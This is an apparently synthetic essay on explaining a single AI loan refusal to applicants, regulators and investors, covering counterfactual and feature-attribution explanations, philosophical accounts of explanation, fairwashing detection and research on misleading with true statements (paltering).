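# Explaining One AI Decision to Audiences with Conflicting Interests

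## One loan refusal and the people who ask about it

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a job or a place at university. Many of these systems use models that nobody can follow by inspecting them. Researchers in explainable AI try to make the outputs of such models understandable. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) traces the need for explanations, which is older than the term "explainable AI", to MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s with a substantial explanation component.

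The provider is whoever gives an explanation, usually the organisation that built or deployed the system. An audience is a person or body that receives the explanation and may act on it. The decision subject is the person the system made the decision about. One decision can have several audiences. A lender that refuses a loan may have to explain the refusal to the applicant, to a regulator and to the investors who finance the lending, and each will use the explanation differently.

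### The refusal

A small invented case shows the difficulty. A lender computes a score for every applicant:

score = income in thousands of euros + 5 × years in the current job − 20 if the applicant lives in district A

The lender approves anyone who scores at least 60. One applicant earns 40,000 euros a year, has held her job for four years and lives in district A, where most residents belong to an ethnic minority. Her score is 40 + 20 − 20 = 40, so the lender refuses her. Any one of three changes would have added exactly the 20 points she needed.

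| Change | Points for income | Points for years in job | Points for district | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 20 | −20 | 40 |
| 20,000 euros more income | 60 | 20 | −20 | 60 |
| Four more years in the job | 40 | 40 | −20 | 60 |
| A home outside district A | 40 | 20 | 0 | 60 |

Combinations also work (10,000 euros more and two more years, for instance), but the three single changes are enough to cause the problem. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) note in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that real systems typically describe a person by dozens or hundreds of features. In this example anyone can check the arithmetic, so any remaining difficulty does not come from the model being a black box.

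The district penalty is also realistic. In July 2015 the finance company Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a man in his thirties from rural Finland who was buying building materials online. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, an outside scoring service had scored him on his place of residence, gender, age and mother tongue, and the company had not looked at his income. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. When he asked for reasons, the company first replied that it did not have to give any, and then that the decision rested on a statistical score. He went to the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who investigated for more than a year and took the matter to a tribunal. The tribunal found multiple discrimination and prohibited the practice, with a conditional fine of 100,000 euros. In a statement carried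 by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, the ombudsman, Kirsi Pimiä, added that other creditors were using similar scoring.

### Three terms for what the lender might say

The lender's formula is an interpretable model, so anyone who has it can see how it works. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) observe in *Trade-offs in Financial AI* that such scorecards remain common in regulated lending because they are easy to audit. For more complicated models, lenders use post-hoc explanations, which are computed after the decision without changing the model. The term also fits this simpler case, because a clerk or a program works out what to say about the refusal after it is made, and the formula stays the same.

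One possible explanation is a feature attribution, a measure of how much each input contributed to the output. To calculate it, the provider has to compare the applicant with somebody. One possible comparison is with an approved applicant who earns 50,000 euros, has six years in the job, lives outside district A and scores 80. The 40-point difference between the two applicants divides into 10 for income, 10 for years in the job and 20 for the district, so the district accounts for half of it. A different comparison would give different contributions. Lenders with complex models often use SHAP, a program that divides up a prediction by a method from game theory, or LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex one for cases close to the applicant's.

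A counterfactual explanation states a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision, such as "you would have received the loan if you had earned 20,000 euros more." Each of the three changes in the table gives one such explanation. Programs that generate counterfactuals generally look for the smallest change that would be enough, so someone has to decide how 20,000 euros compares with four years or a change of address.

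### Who would do what

Suppose the lender gives only one of the three counterfactuals. What happens next depends on who hears it.

| Audience | "More income" | "More years in the job" | "A different district" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | Reapplies after a rise, if one is in reach | Waits, or tries another lender | Contests the refusal |
| The regulator | Sees an ordinary lending criterion | Probably the same, but may ask about younger applicants | Investigates |
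| An investor buying the loans | Pays more | Pays a little more | Pays less |
| Other applicants | Earn more, or overstate their income | Stay in their jobs, or backdate their contracts | Move, or give a false address |

The income and job answers offer the applicant recourse, a chance of a better decision in future if she changes something. Moving house would also be recourse, but it would be unreasonable to ask that of her. The district answer also gives her grounds to contest the decision already made and try to have the lender revoke it. If she hears only about her income, she may spend years working towards 60,000 euros without learning that she had grounds for complaint.

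Regulators react mainly to the district. The case of Earnest Operations, a student loan company, is a close American parallel. In *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that the company's model used the average default rate for an applicant's school, and that this variable was more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than White ones. It also alleged that Earnest sent inaccurate refusal notices, which kept applicants from understanding their creditworthiness. Earnest settled and agreed to drop the variable.

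"The regulator" is more than one audience. Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman asked whether Svea Ekonomi's scoring was discriminatory, while the Data Protection Ombudsman asked whether applicants could understand the grounds for a decision. The Data Protection Ombudsman found that the company's notices did not make this possible, as the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) reported in *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019). The financial supervisor, FIN-FSA (2026), reviewed lenders more generally and found that some had never assessed their scoring criteria against equality law.

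An investor cares about the loans that the lender did make, so it is reassuring to learn that the lender turns away people with low incomes. Learning about the district penalty could either reassure or worry the investor. Approved borrowers in district A must have scored at least 80 points on income and years in the job, so they may well be the safest in the pool. But a regulator may forbid the penalty, which would leave the investor with a lender that owes money and has to rebuild its score. The table assumes that the legal risk matters more, which may not be true for every investor.

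If the explanation gets around, other applicants learn from it too. Some will improve their finances before they apply, as the lender would like, but others will overstate their income or give a cousin's address as their own. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), counterfactuals are the explanations closest to what a rejected applicant can use, and also the most useful for gaming the model. Martens and colleagues give the example of a bank that reveals its threshold by telling an applicant she would have succeeded with an income above 3,000 dollars.

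The audiences' interests conflict with one another's as well as with the lender's. The refused applicant gains if the district penalty becomes public. An investor who has already bought the loans may lose by it, while one who is still negotiating would want to know about the penalty and would prefer that nobody else did. If the lender has a fixed sum to lend and drops the penalty, it may have to raise the threshold, and people outside district A who now just qualify with 60 would lose their loans. Publishing exact thresholds helps honest applicants plan, but it also makes cheating easier. If enough people cheat, the investor ends up with worse loans and the lender tightens its terms for everybody. Even the applicant and the regulator can have different aims. She wants her loan, while the Finnish tribunal's order dealt with how the company would treat people from then on.

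### Cooperative and adversarial contexts

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative contexts, in which provider and audience share a goal, from adversarial contexts, in which their interests conflict. Their cooperative examples include debugging a model, scientific research, and a company developing a skin cancer detector with the doctors who use it. The company and the doctors both want the most informative explanation available because they want the detector to work. The standard adversarial example is a refused loan. The bank expects that the customer may use the explanation against it, so it has little reason to offer real insight and some reason to make the decision hard to contest. Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations cannot fulfill the law's purpose for them in adversarial contexts. Their argument depends on how many different explanations a single decision allows.

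The loan case suggests that a context can be cooperative for one true answer and adversarial for another, even between the same two parties. The lender and the applicant would both like her to return with an income of 60,000 euros a year, so the lender can be as helpful about income as any doctor's software supplier. But their interests conflict over the district. The lender's helpfulness about income is therefore no evidence that it has been open about the rest.

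Weller (2017), in *Challenges for Transparency*, had already distinguished the audience of an explanation from its beneficiary. When a shop explains to a customer why it recommends a product, the customer is the audience, but the shop profits if the customer clicks. Weller warned that a deployer may choose, from many explanations faithful to the system, one that serves its own goals. The lender in the loan case has three faithful explanations to choose from. If it mentions only income, its audience is the applicant, but the beneficiary is quite possibly the lender itself.

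### The advice to fit the explanation to the listener

Most practical guidance starts instead from the observation that people differ in what they know and in what they need an explanation for. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018), an influential early example, replaces the question of whether a system is interpretable with the question of whom it is interpretable to. It distinguishes six roles: those who create the system, operate it, make decisions with it, are subject to those decisions, supplied the data, or examine it from outside. One of its scenarios is a loan application. The paper also acknowledges that the applicant's goals can clash with the lender's, and that a lender may worry that an applicant who understands the system will game it.

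That worry is less prominent in a companion paper from an overlapping team, *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*. Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018) sorted people into developers, theorists, ethicists and users, and called their concerns "broadly compatible" though not identical. Their example of users included an insurance company's staff, its director and its clients, which would put the refused applicant in the same group as the director of the lender that refused her. They conceded in a footnote that decision subjects might belong with the ethicists, depending on how empowered those subjects feel. Their proposal was more careful. Instead of separate tailored explanations, they imagined a single layered one, with traces of the model's workings at the bottom and broader assurances on top, from which each recipient would unpack what they needed. That would at least tie every version to the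 same record, although somebody would still have to decide who may open which layer.

Later work mostly refined the categories. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) criticised fixed roles as too coarse and too static. Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, objected that matching methods to six kinds of recipient leaves out ethical and social values, and the policy-makers and ethicists who also judge explanations. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed professionals who had developed or used AI systems and found that some needed to understand the system well enough to explain it to someone else. In the loan case, an explanation given to one audience may therefore reach another second-hand.

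Tailoring explanations to their audience is now standard advice, especially in finance. *Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025) proposes using language models to put explanations into words for non-experts, to build trust. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) reports guidance from international insurance supervisors under which auditors and supervisors receive fuller technical information than policyholders. In 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, consulted on a set of sound practices, the eighth of which includes "appropriate transparency tailored to different stakeholders."

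The loan case shows how a shorter explanation can leave its recipient worse off, even without bad intent. Much of this advice assumes that the short version only condenses the long one and harms nobody. CFA Institute's *Explainable AI in Finance* (2025), a guide from the professional body for investment analysts, recommends fairness metrics and traceable documentation for regulators, and clear, simple, actionable text for consumers. Its sample counterfactual is about earning 5,000 dollars more. The applicant is the only one with a refusal to contest, but a lender that followed the guide exactly could easily discuss the district with the regulator and only income with the applicant.

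Some recent authors acknowledge competition between audiences, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes "partially competing" requirements for a system that blocks suspected fraud. Compliance officers want records from which they can reconstruct a decision, and analysts want something they can read quickly. A provider with enough money could satisfy both. More money would not resolve the conflict between an applicant who wants the district penalty known and an investor who has already paid for the loans. Martens and colleagues come closer to that problem. They describe a bank that tells a woman to raise her income, lengthen her job tenure and borrow less, but intentionally leaves out that a man with her record would have got the loan.

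Suppose the lender explains the refusal by citing income to the applicant, years in the job to the investor, and the district to the regulator. Every statement is correct. Are the explanations truthful if the applicant comes away believing that her address made no difference? Are they consistent, meaning that one decision rule could make all of them true? How could someone who had heard only one of them tell whether they are consistent?

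## How different explanations of one decision can all be true

The lender's three statements about the refusal, which cite income, years in the job and the district, can all be true at once. They can look like rivals because people often speak of *the* reason for a refusal, as if there could be only one. Bas van Fraassen and David Lewis, two philosophers who wrote influential accounts of explanation in the 1980s, disagreed about what explaining is, but the three statements are compatible on either account.

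### Explanations as answers to why-questions

In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, van Fraassen (1980) describes an explanation as an answer to a why-question, which has three components. The topic is the fact to be explained, here the lender's refusal. The contrast class is the set of alternatives the questioner has in mind, which may be just "refused" and "approved". The relevance relation determines what kind of thing counts as a reason. Someone who asks why blood circulates may want the mechanism (the heart pumps it) or the function (it brings oxygen to the tissues), and neither answer would satisfy someone who wanted the other.

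Changing the contrast also changes the answer. Adam ate the apple rather than a pear because Eve offered him an apple, but that does not explain why he ate it rather than refusing it. We would need to know his motives to explain that.

Suppose the lender says that it refused the applicant, rather than approving her, because she lives in district A. On van Fraassen's analysis, the lender is making four claims: that it refused her, that it did not approve her, that she lives in district A, and that her address is relevant in the sense the questioner intended. An answer that cites her income has to meet the same four conditions, but meeting them doesn't make the district answer false. The audiences differ mainly in what they consider relevant. The applicant, for instance, wants something she can change or challenge, while the ombudsman looks for criteria that disadvantage a protected group.

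Van Fraassen also suggested, with what he admitted was less confidence, that we rank answers by how probable the stated reason is, how strongly it favours the topic over the alternatives, and whether another answer makes it irrelevant. In his example, a university admits women at a lower rate than men, but only because women tend to apply to departments with low admission rates. "Janet is a woman" seems to explain why she was rejected. Once we learn that she applied to history, her sex makes no further difference to the odds, so the department is the better answer.

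In the loan case, the applicant's income, years in the job and district tie for first place in this ranking. A reason gets the highest mark if it implies the topic when added to the background information. If the background contains the formula and any two of the applicant's three facts, the third implies a refusal, so each fact gets the highest mark against a different background. Van Fraassen treated the choice of background as another matter of context, and said that neither he nor the other theorists had much to say about how people make it.

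Alan Garfinkel independently reached a similar view in 1981, according to *50 words for snow 6 explanations and phenomena*, on the blog Evolving Thoughts. Both held that "Why P?" is short for "Why P rather than Q?". *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* (online 2022) replies that the plain and contrastive readings, properly understood, should be equivalent. That may well be right, since one can always ask the plain question why the lender refused this applicant and approved a typical one. Either way, the questioner has to supply the comparison.

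### Explanations as pieces of a causal history

Lewis (1986) argued in *Causal Explanation* that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. A car crash's history may include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and whatever made the driver reckless. If one person blames the tyre, another the drink and a third the driver's upbringing, Lewis saw them as disagreeing about which part of that history matters for the purpose at hand, not about what it contains.

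The refusal also has a long history, which includes the three facts about the applicant, the weights, the threshold and whatever led somebody to put the district into the formula. Kasirzadeh makes this point with Nora, an invented job applicant whom an algorithm rejects. The training data, the learning procedure, the algorithm's reasoning, the choice of features to represent Nora and her own details all help to explain the rejection. Most explanation methods cover only the algorithm's reasoning or the applicant's details. So the lender could truthfully cite more than those three facts, and some of the others might interest a regulator more.

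Lewis also covered questions about why one thing happened rather than another. To answer one, we cite causes of what happened that would not have been causes of the alternative. For example, he visited Melbourne rather than Oxford because Monash University invited him. His liking for good philosophy and plenty of trains doesn't answer the question, because it would have been among the causes wherever he went.

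In the loan case, the answer depends on how we imagine the approval. If we imagine the applicant with a higher income but still living in district A, her income explains the refusal, whereas if we imagine her living elsewhere on the same income, the district explains it. Van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980) describes the same effect using an example from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson, in which a civic planner blames a road death on the tall shrubbery at the bend and a carriage-builder blames it on the brakes. The planner takes the brakes as given and imagines a clear view, while the carriage-builder takes the shrubbery as given and imagines better brakes. Both are right about the accident, although nobody can make both sets of assumptions at once.

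If context alone decides what is relevant, a lender could declare any fact about the applicant relevant, even the weekday on which she applied. In *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, Kitcher and Salmon (1987) object that van Fraassen must either accept that anything can count as an explanation or admit an objective constraint that his philosophy of science cannot accommodate. The loan case is easier than science because the formula supplies the constraint. The score does not depend on the weekday, so a faithful explanation, one that correctly describes how the model behaves, cannot cite it, whatever the questioner's interests.

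### One refusal, two attributions

Feature attributions have a built-in contrast because the provider compares the applicant with a reference group. If the score is a weighted sum of its inputs, each input's contribution is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the group's average. Interventional SHAP gives the same result for such a score. Suppose the lender can choose between two reference groups. The first is all approved applicants, who have an average income of 55,000 euros and an average of six years in the job, and 10% of whom live in district A. The second is all applicants from district A, approved or not, who average 52,000 euros and five years.

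| Points for | The applicant | Typical approved applicants | Her difference from them | Applicants from district A | Her difference from them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 55 | −15 | 52 | −12 |
| Years in job | 20 | 30 | −10 | 25 | −5 |
| District | −20 | −2 | −18 | −20 | 0 |
| Score | 40 | 83 | −43 | 57 | −17 |

Both calculations are correct, and in each the contributions add up to the gap between the scores. The district is the largest factor when the comparison is with typical approved applicants, but it contributes nothing when the comparison is with applicants from district A, because they all receive the same penalty.

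The district's contribution is −20 times the share of the reference group that lives outside district A, so a provider can get any figure from −20 to 0 by choosing a group with the right mix. If the group's average income stays at 55,000 euros, the district stops being the largest factor once more than a quarter of the group lives in district A. Bordt and colleagues show a similar effect in an artificial dataset of two population groups, which they suggest imagining as men and women applying for credit. When they changed the reference from one group to the whole dataset, almost all of the attribution moved from one feature to the other, although the model and the person stayed the same.

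One set of figures shows why the applicant scored lower than the people the lender typically approves, and the other shows why she scored lower than other applicants from her district. The average score in district A is 57, which is below the threshold of 60, so comparing her with her neighbours does not explain why she was refused *rather than approved*. She could fairly object that this does not answer her question. Even if the figures are correct, the choice of comparison could mislead her. Insisting on a comparison with successful applicants would not solve the problem, because the lender could compare her with approved applicants from district A. They also carry the penalty, so the district's contribution would again be zero.

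Some methods use no reference group. Multiplying each input by its weight, for example, gives 40 for income, 20 for years in the job and −20 for the district, which makes the district the only factor that counted against her. So even a formula with three inputs has several correct attributions that rank the factors differently.

### The argument from choice

Bordt and colleagues build their case against post-hoc explanations on this kind of freedom. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

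1. The law wants explanations so that people can trust a decision, contest it or do better next time, and an explanation serves these purposes only if it is true.
2. Many different explanations of one decision are admissible, and there is no principled way to choose among them.
3. For a complicated model, there is no unique true reason behind the decision that could show which explanation is correct.
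4. The provider makes the choice, and in an adversarial context it will choose what suits its own interests.
5. Post-hoc explanations therefore cannot do what the law wants of them in adversarial contexts.

Two arguments support the claim that a decision has no single true reason. The first is that explanation methods can only use the limited information the model has. If a medical model has data on age and blood pressure but not on smoking, an explanation program may suggest age as the cause of a disease when the real cause is a smoking habit that nobody recorded. The second is that, even within those limits, there is no mathematically unique way to divide the output of a complicated function among its inputs. LIME, SHAP and measures based on counterfactuals rest on different assumptions, all of which seem reasonable, and they give different results.

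The provider can influence the outcome through the explanation method, the method's settings, the exact shape of the model's decision boundary, and the reference group. Bordt and colleagues also argue that an outside examiner could test whether the explanations fit the model only with permission to run cases through it. An examiner with that permission would do better to ignore the explanations and test the model for discrimination directly.

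### The experiments

To show that methods disagree, Bordt and colleagues trained a model on 1994 American census data to predict whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars. The model was right 87% of the time. They then applied four attribution methods to its prediction for one person: two versions of SHAP, LIME, and a measure built on the counterfactual program DiCE. One version of SHAP attributed much of the prediction to age, while the DiCE measure ranked capital gains first. An expert might object that the methods measure different things and so shouldn't be expected to agree. Bordt and colleagues reply in a footnote that this is exactly what they wanted to bring out. The reply is fair, but if the methods measure different things, their disagreement does not show that any of the four is wrong.

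The counterfactuals were even more plentiful. On the German Credit data, a standard collection that describes borrowers by 20 features, the researchers found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. Even the loan case, which has only three inputs, allows unlimited counterfactuals that combine extra income with extra years. With 20 inputs, a provider can probably find one to suit almost any purpose.

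Other experiments varied the model. Bordt and colleagues trained two kinds of model on the German Credit data, gradient-boosted trees (which combine many small decision trees) and logistic regression (which adds up weighted inputs). Their accuracy was similar, at 76% and 74%. For a typical person on whom the models agreed, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for the trees also worked for the regression. On diabetes records, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP attributions could differ even for patients who got the same prediction from both. On breast cancer data, a linear model had many counterfactuals that changed a single measurement, while an equally good forest of decision trees had none.

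A counterfactual can be true of the trees and false of the regression, but a lender that used the trees has to report what is true of the trees. The provider can use differences between models to shape its explanations only by choosing its model with them in mind before it makes the decision. By contrast, it can still choose the explanation method or reference group after the applicant has complained.

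Using the breast cancer data again, Bordt and colleagues trained one classifier properly, to 96% accuracy, and another on random labels, so it learned nothing useful. They report that the SHAP attributions for the two were hard to tell apart, so a reader could hardly tell from them whether the model was any good. Most of this evidence consists of examples, with the first few people in each test set shown in a supplement, so it shows that large disagreements happen but not how often.

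### Many true reasons and many false ones

The claim that no unique true reason exists is correct for the loan, but some explanations would still be false. The lender cannot truthfully say that 5,000 euros more would have been enough, because the score would have been 45. Nor can it truthfully say that the applicant's address made no difference to her score. Bordt and colleagues agree that sanity checks can exclude unreasonable methods, such as one whose output does not respond to changes in the model. But they argue that when two methods pass the checks, nobody can establish that one of them is "more correct".

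Contesting a decision does not require a unique reason either. The applicant has grounds to challenge the decision if the district penalty is one of several true reasons, provided that she hears about it. The main obstacle is the lender's freedom to decide which reason she hears. A rule could restrict that freedom without settling what the true reason is. It might prescribe one reference group for all lenders, or require them to report every input that could have reversed the decision by itself. Accounting rules similarly settle by convention what nobody could settle by argument. A list drawn from three inputs would be short, but somebody would have to shorten a list drawn from hundreds, which would bring back some of the discretion.

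Lewis held that one true statement about an event's causal history contains all the others, and he called it the whole explanation. In that sense a decision does have a unique true explanation, though Lewis thought it very unlikely that anyone could ever know or convey all of it. For the refusal, it would include whatever led somebody to put the district into the formula. The last part of the history is the computation itself, which is short enough to write down because it involves only the three facts, the weights and the threshold. Different explanations arise when people extract different parts of the history. A large model's complete computation also exists, but nobody could take it in, and Lewis counted giving people more than they can handle as one way to explain badly. Bordt and colleagues are right that no extract is the uniquely correct one, but each extract can still be true or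 false of the same causal history.

A causal standard also narrows the choice of factors. Suppose the lender records each applicant's first language but gives it no weight, and that everyone in district A, and nobody outside it, speaks a minority language. A method based only on correlations between inputs and refusals might attribute part of a refusal to language, while a method that changes only the language entry and recomputes the score would attribute none of it to language. But the causal standard does not determine the reference group, since both sets of attributions in the table meet it and still differ on the district.

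Simple models may escape part of the problem. Bordt and colleagues expect that much of their criticism would not apply to inherently interpretable models, though they knew of no research on such models in adversarial settings. In a popular summary for Machine Learning for Science, they also allow that some decisions may have simple explanations. The loan case only partly supports this, because even the lender's formula permits three single-change counterfactuals and any number of attributions. But because the formula is simple, anyone who has it can work out all three changes, check the lender's figures and try another reference group. If the lender keeps the formula to itself, the applicant is hardly better off than with a black box.

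### Scoring explanations without a right answer

Recent work suggests that competing explanations can be ranked. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure called AXE for feature attributions on tabular data. Under this measure, a good attribution picks out the inputs that best predict the model's output. To score an attribution, AXE keeps only the few inputs that the attribution ranks highest. It then finds the people in the data who are closest on those inputs to the person whose decision is being explained, and checks how well the model's outputs for these neighbours predict its output for that person.

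In one example, a neural network predicted that a patient had diabetes, and four methods gave conflicting attributions. With four inputs and five neighbours, SHAP scored 1.0, integrated gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and plain gradients 0.4. A score of 0.4 means only two of the five nearest neighbours received the same prediction as the patient.

Rawal and colleagues designed the measure around three principles: the preferred explanation should be able to change with the person, it should be able to change with the model, and it should not depend on how the model treats artificial cases unlike any in the data. They argue that older measures break at least one of these. Some compare every attribution with a fixed "right answer", such as the weights of a linear model, and use only the order and the signs. A model with weights of 0.99 and 0.01 then gets the same preferred explanation as one with weights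 of 0.99 and 0.98. Others alter the inputs artificially and track how the output changes, much as LIME and SHAP do, so they tend to miss what those methods miss.

The main test used models that discriminate by sex or race but have been altered so that LIME or SHAP points to a harmless decoy feature. This is a form of fairwashing, the use of explanations to make an unfair model look fair. In all ten set-ups, which used credit and criminal justice data, AXE scored attributions to the protected feature (0.96 to 1.0) above attributions to the decoys (0.68 to 0.77). Two older measures that work by altering inputs failed in half of their combined tests.

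Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, apply the measure to sets of models that make similar predictions by different means. They report a 100% success rate in detecting fairwashed explanations. They call the 2025 paper the extended version of this work, so the figure is probably the same result rather than a second confirmation.

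AXE gives a principled reason to prefer one attribution over another, which Bordt and colleagues did not think was available. But that preference depends on the explanation's purpose. In the loan case, comparing her with approved applicants ranks district first, and comparing her with her neighbours ranks income first. If AXE scored each attribution on its top factor alone, the higher score would go to the one whose factor better predicts the lender's decisions about similar people. The lower-scoring attribution would still be correct for the comparison it was based on. AXE also can't assess the three counterfactuals, and computing it requires the lender's data and the model's outputs, which a refused applicant does not have.

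The 2026 paper also claims that AXE can determine when a model uses protected attributes. The mother tongue example suggests a limit to this claim. If language and district coincide perfectly, a person's nearest neighbours by language are also their nearest neighbours by district. AXE therefore gives the same score to an attribution that names the language and one that names the district, although only the second is faithful to the formula. Distinguishing them would require testing the model on an artificial case, such as a resident of district A with a different mother tongue, because the data contain no such person. AXE avoids artificial cases by design because fairwashing attacks exploit them.

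## When a true explanation misleads

A lender can write only true sentences about its formula and still leave the applicant with a false belief about why it refused her. A refusal letter can mislead in at least four ways.

| Failure | What the lender writes | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A false statement | "You have been in your job for two years." | She has been there for four. |
| An unfaithful description of the model | "Our system refuses everyone who earns less than 60,000 euros." | On her 40,000 euros she would have scored 60, and got the loan, if she lived outside district A. |
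| A true statement that implies something false | "We refused you because of your income. With 20,000 euros more a year, you would have received the loan." | Both sentences are correct, but she may conclude that her address made no difference. |
| Silence about a fact she needs | "You scored 40. We approve applicants who score at least 60." | She does not learn that her address cost her 20 points. |

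The applicant can correct the mistake about her job herself, but to catch the unfaithful description she would need to see the formula or hear of someone who got a loan on less than 60,000 euros. She can't tell from her own case, because the invented rule correctly predicts that the lender would refuse her. The lender may not know the rule is wrong either, if it relies on a program that fits simple rules to a complicated model.

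The letter about her score may not give her a false belief, since she may realise that she doesn't know where she lost points. But if she phones to say she assumes her address played no part, a clerk who knows it did and doesn't correct her leaves her with a false belief. The letter about her income is the hardest to judge because it contains no error to correct.

### What the income letter implies

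The philosopher Paul Grice described conversation as a cooperative activity with four maxims, which *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) lists as Quantity, Quality, Relation and Manner. Speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more, say only what they have grounds to think true, keep to the point, and be clear. Listeners assume that speakers are following these maxims, so they often take a speaker to mean more than the words state. Grice called this extra meaning an implicature.

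In *What's the Good of Language?*, Berstler gives the example of Judith, whose brother asks what she thinks of his cake. She finds it disgusting but tells him it is the best dessert she has had all week, which is true because the only other one was a burnt baking experiment. Her brother assumes she is answering his question, so he takes her to mean that the cake is good.

The refused applicant can reason in much the same way. The lender has the formula and appears to be telling her why it refused her. She assumes that a helpful lender would have mentioned anything else that could have changed the outcome by itself. The lender mentioned only her income, so she concludes that nothing else would have helped.

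Under Grice's test, a speaker can cancel an implicature without contradiction. The lender could have written, "We refused you because of your income, although a different address would also have been enough for approval." That sentence is odd but consistent, so the original letter did not assert that only income mattered. If the lender had written "*only* because of your income", the letter would have been false.

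Nobody seems to have directly tested how refused applicants read such a sentence. Some may take it to mean only that income was the main problem, but that would also be wrong, because a different address would have added the same 20 points.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research on explanation, reports the psychologist Denis Hilton's argument that explanations are conversations and so should follow Grice's maxims. The maxim of Quantity warns against saying too much as well as too little, which seems to favour short letters. But a short letter works only if the reader can trust the writer to have left out nothing that matters to her. A lender that leaves out the district for brevity relies on that trust.

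A true explanation can mislead one audience but not another. If a lender's letter mentions only income, the applicant may conclude that their address did not affect the decision. An examiner at the regulator, who expects lenders to choose their words carefully, might conclude nothing about the address.

### Paltering

*Paltering* (Schauer and Zeckhauser, 2009) revived an uncommon word for misleading people without saying anything false. It defines a full lie by three elements: the speaker intends to deceive, the words are literally false, and the listener ends up with a false belief. A palter lacks only the literal falsehood. One of the two writers makes furniture, and he can palter just by saying "thank you" when a friend admires a shop-bought desk in his office. *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood* (Saul, 2021) contrasts the lie "I'm an expert on statistics" with the truthful "I've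 appeared on a United Nations Statistical Commission Panel".

The lender is paltering, or deliberately misleading with a true statement, only if it cited income in the letter to hide the district's role in the decision. If its software reported the first change it found that would have reversed the decision, nobody paltered, but the applicant is just as badly informed.

Schauer and Zeckhauser conjecture that palters do more harm in total than lies. Palters are harder to detect and prove, and a palterer who gets caught can claim that the listener misunderstood. There may also be only one or two ways to lie about something but many ways to palter. The loan case fits this last point, since the lender has many accurate explanations to choose from. In the abstract of a working paper on the same subject, Schauer and Zeckhauser suggest that penalties for harmful paltering, when someone can prove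 it, should be at least as stiff as those for lying.

### What negotiators gain by it

In *Artful Paltering* (2017), Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues surveyed 184 executives on a negotiation course at Harvard Business School. Of these, 52% admitted to paltering (misleading people with true statements) in some or most of their negotiations, and 21% admitted to telling outright lies that often. About a third (32%) considered their palters honest, while only 5% considered their lies honest.

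In an online experiment, 550 people imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start. A buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. Half the participants could tell the truth or lie, and the other half could tell the truth or palter by saying that the car had started without trouble in freezing weather the week before. Telling the truth gave a 30% chance of a one-dollar bonus, lying 80% and paltering 60%. Although paltering was less likely than lying to earn the bonus, 71% of those who could palter did so, compared with 55% of those who could lie. No participant chose between lying and paltering, so the preference for paltering is inferred from comparing the two groups.

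Another experiment measured how much negotiators gain by paltering face to face. Eighty students each played the owner of land worth much more for commercial development than for housing. The buyers were trained assistants who always planned to develop it commercially. When the students asked about the buyers' plans, the assistants told the truth, lied, or paltered with lines such as "We have only ever developed residential property before." Afterwards the researchers revealed the real plans.

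| Buyer's answer | Lowest price sellers would accept | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Buyer's honesty, rated out of 7 after the truth came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | $53.6 million | 92% | 6.0 |
| Palter | $46.5 million | 8% | 3.0 |
| Lie | $45.2 million | 3% | 2.3 |

Paltering deceived sellers about as well as lying did, gained about as much, and seemed about as dishonest to them once they found out. None of these differences was statistically significant.

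The gain was less clear when both sides were ordinary participants. In 98 online negotiations, buyers told to palter made 16% more profit on the deals they closed than buyers told to be honest. But they failed to reach a deal 15% of the time, compared with 2% for the other group, and the advantage disappeared once Rogers and colleagues included the failed negotiations. Buyers in the paltering group rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while the sellers they had dealt with rated it at 2.8. Twenty percent of the buyers told to be honest paltered anyway.

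Paltering looks worse when it answers a direct question. In another experiment, 255 people imagined that they had paltered about a car's engine. Those who had done so in reply to a buyer's question about the engine rated themselves 2.7 out of 7 for ethics, while those who had not been asked rated themselves 3.4. By that standard, the income letter is worse if the applicant has already asked whether her address counted.

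The survey of executives in *Artful Paltering* needs more caution than the paper's other studies. Francesca Gino, one of the paper's co-authors, has faced allegations of data fabrication in other papers, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page where the co-authors report who handled the paper's data, three of the other four state that she was involved in collecting data for the survey but not for any of the other studies. The fourth, Zeckhauser, says he does not know.

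The comparison with lenders is also imperfect. Sellers punished palterers because the experimenters told the sellers the truth, and Rogers and colleagues did not measure how often people discover palters in ordinary life. A refused applicant who never sees the formula may not find out, in which case the lender's reputation would not suffer.

### Explanations that match the model's outputs

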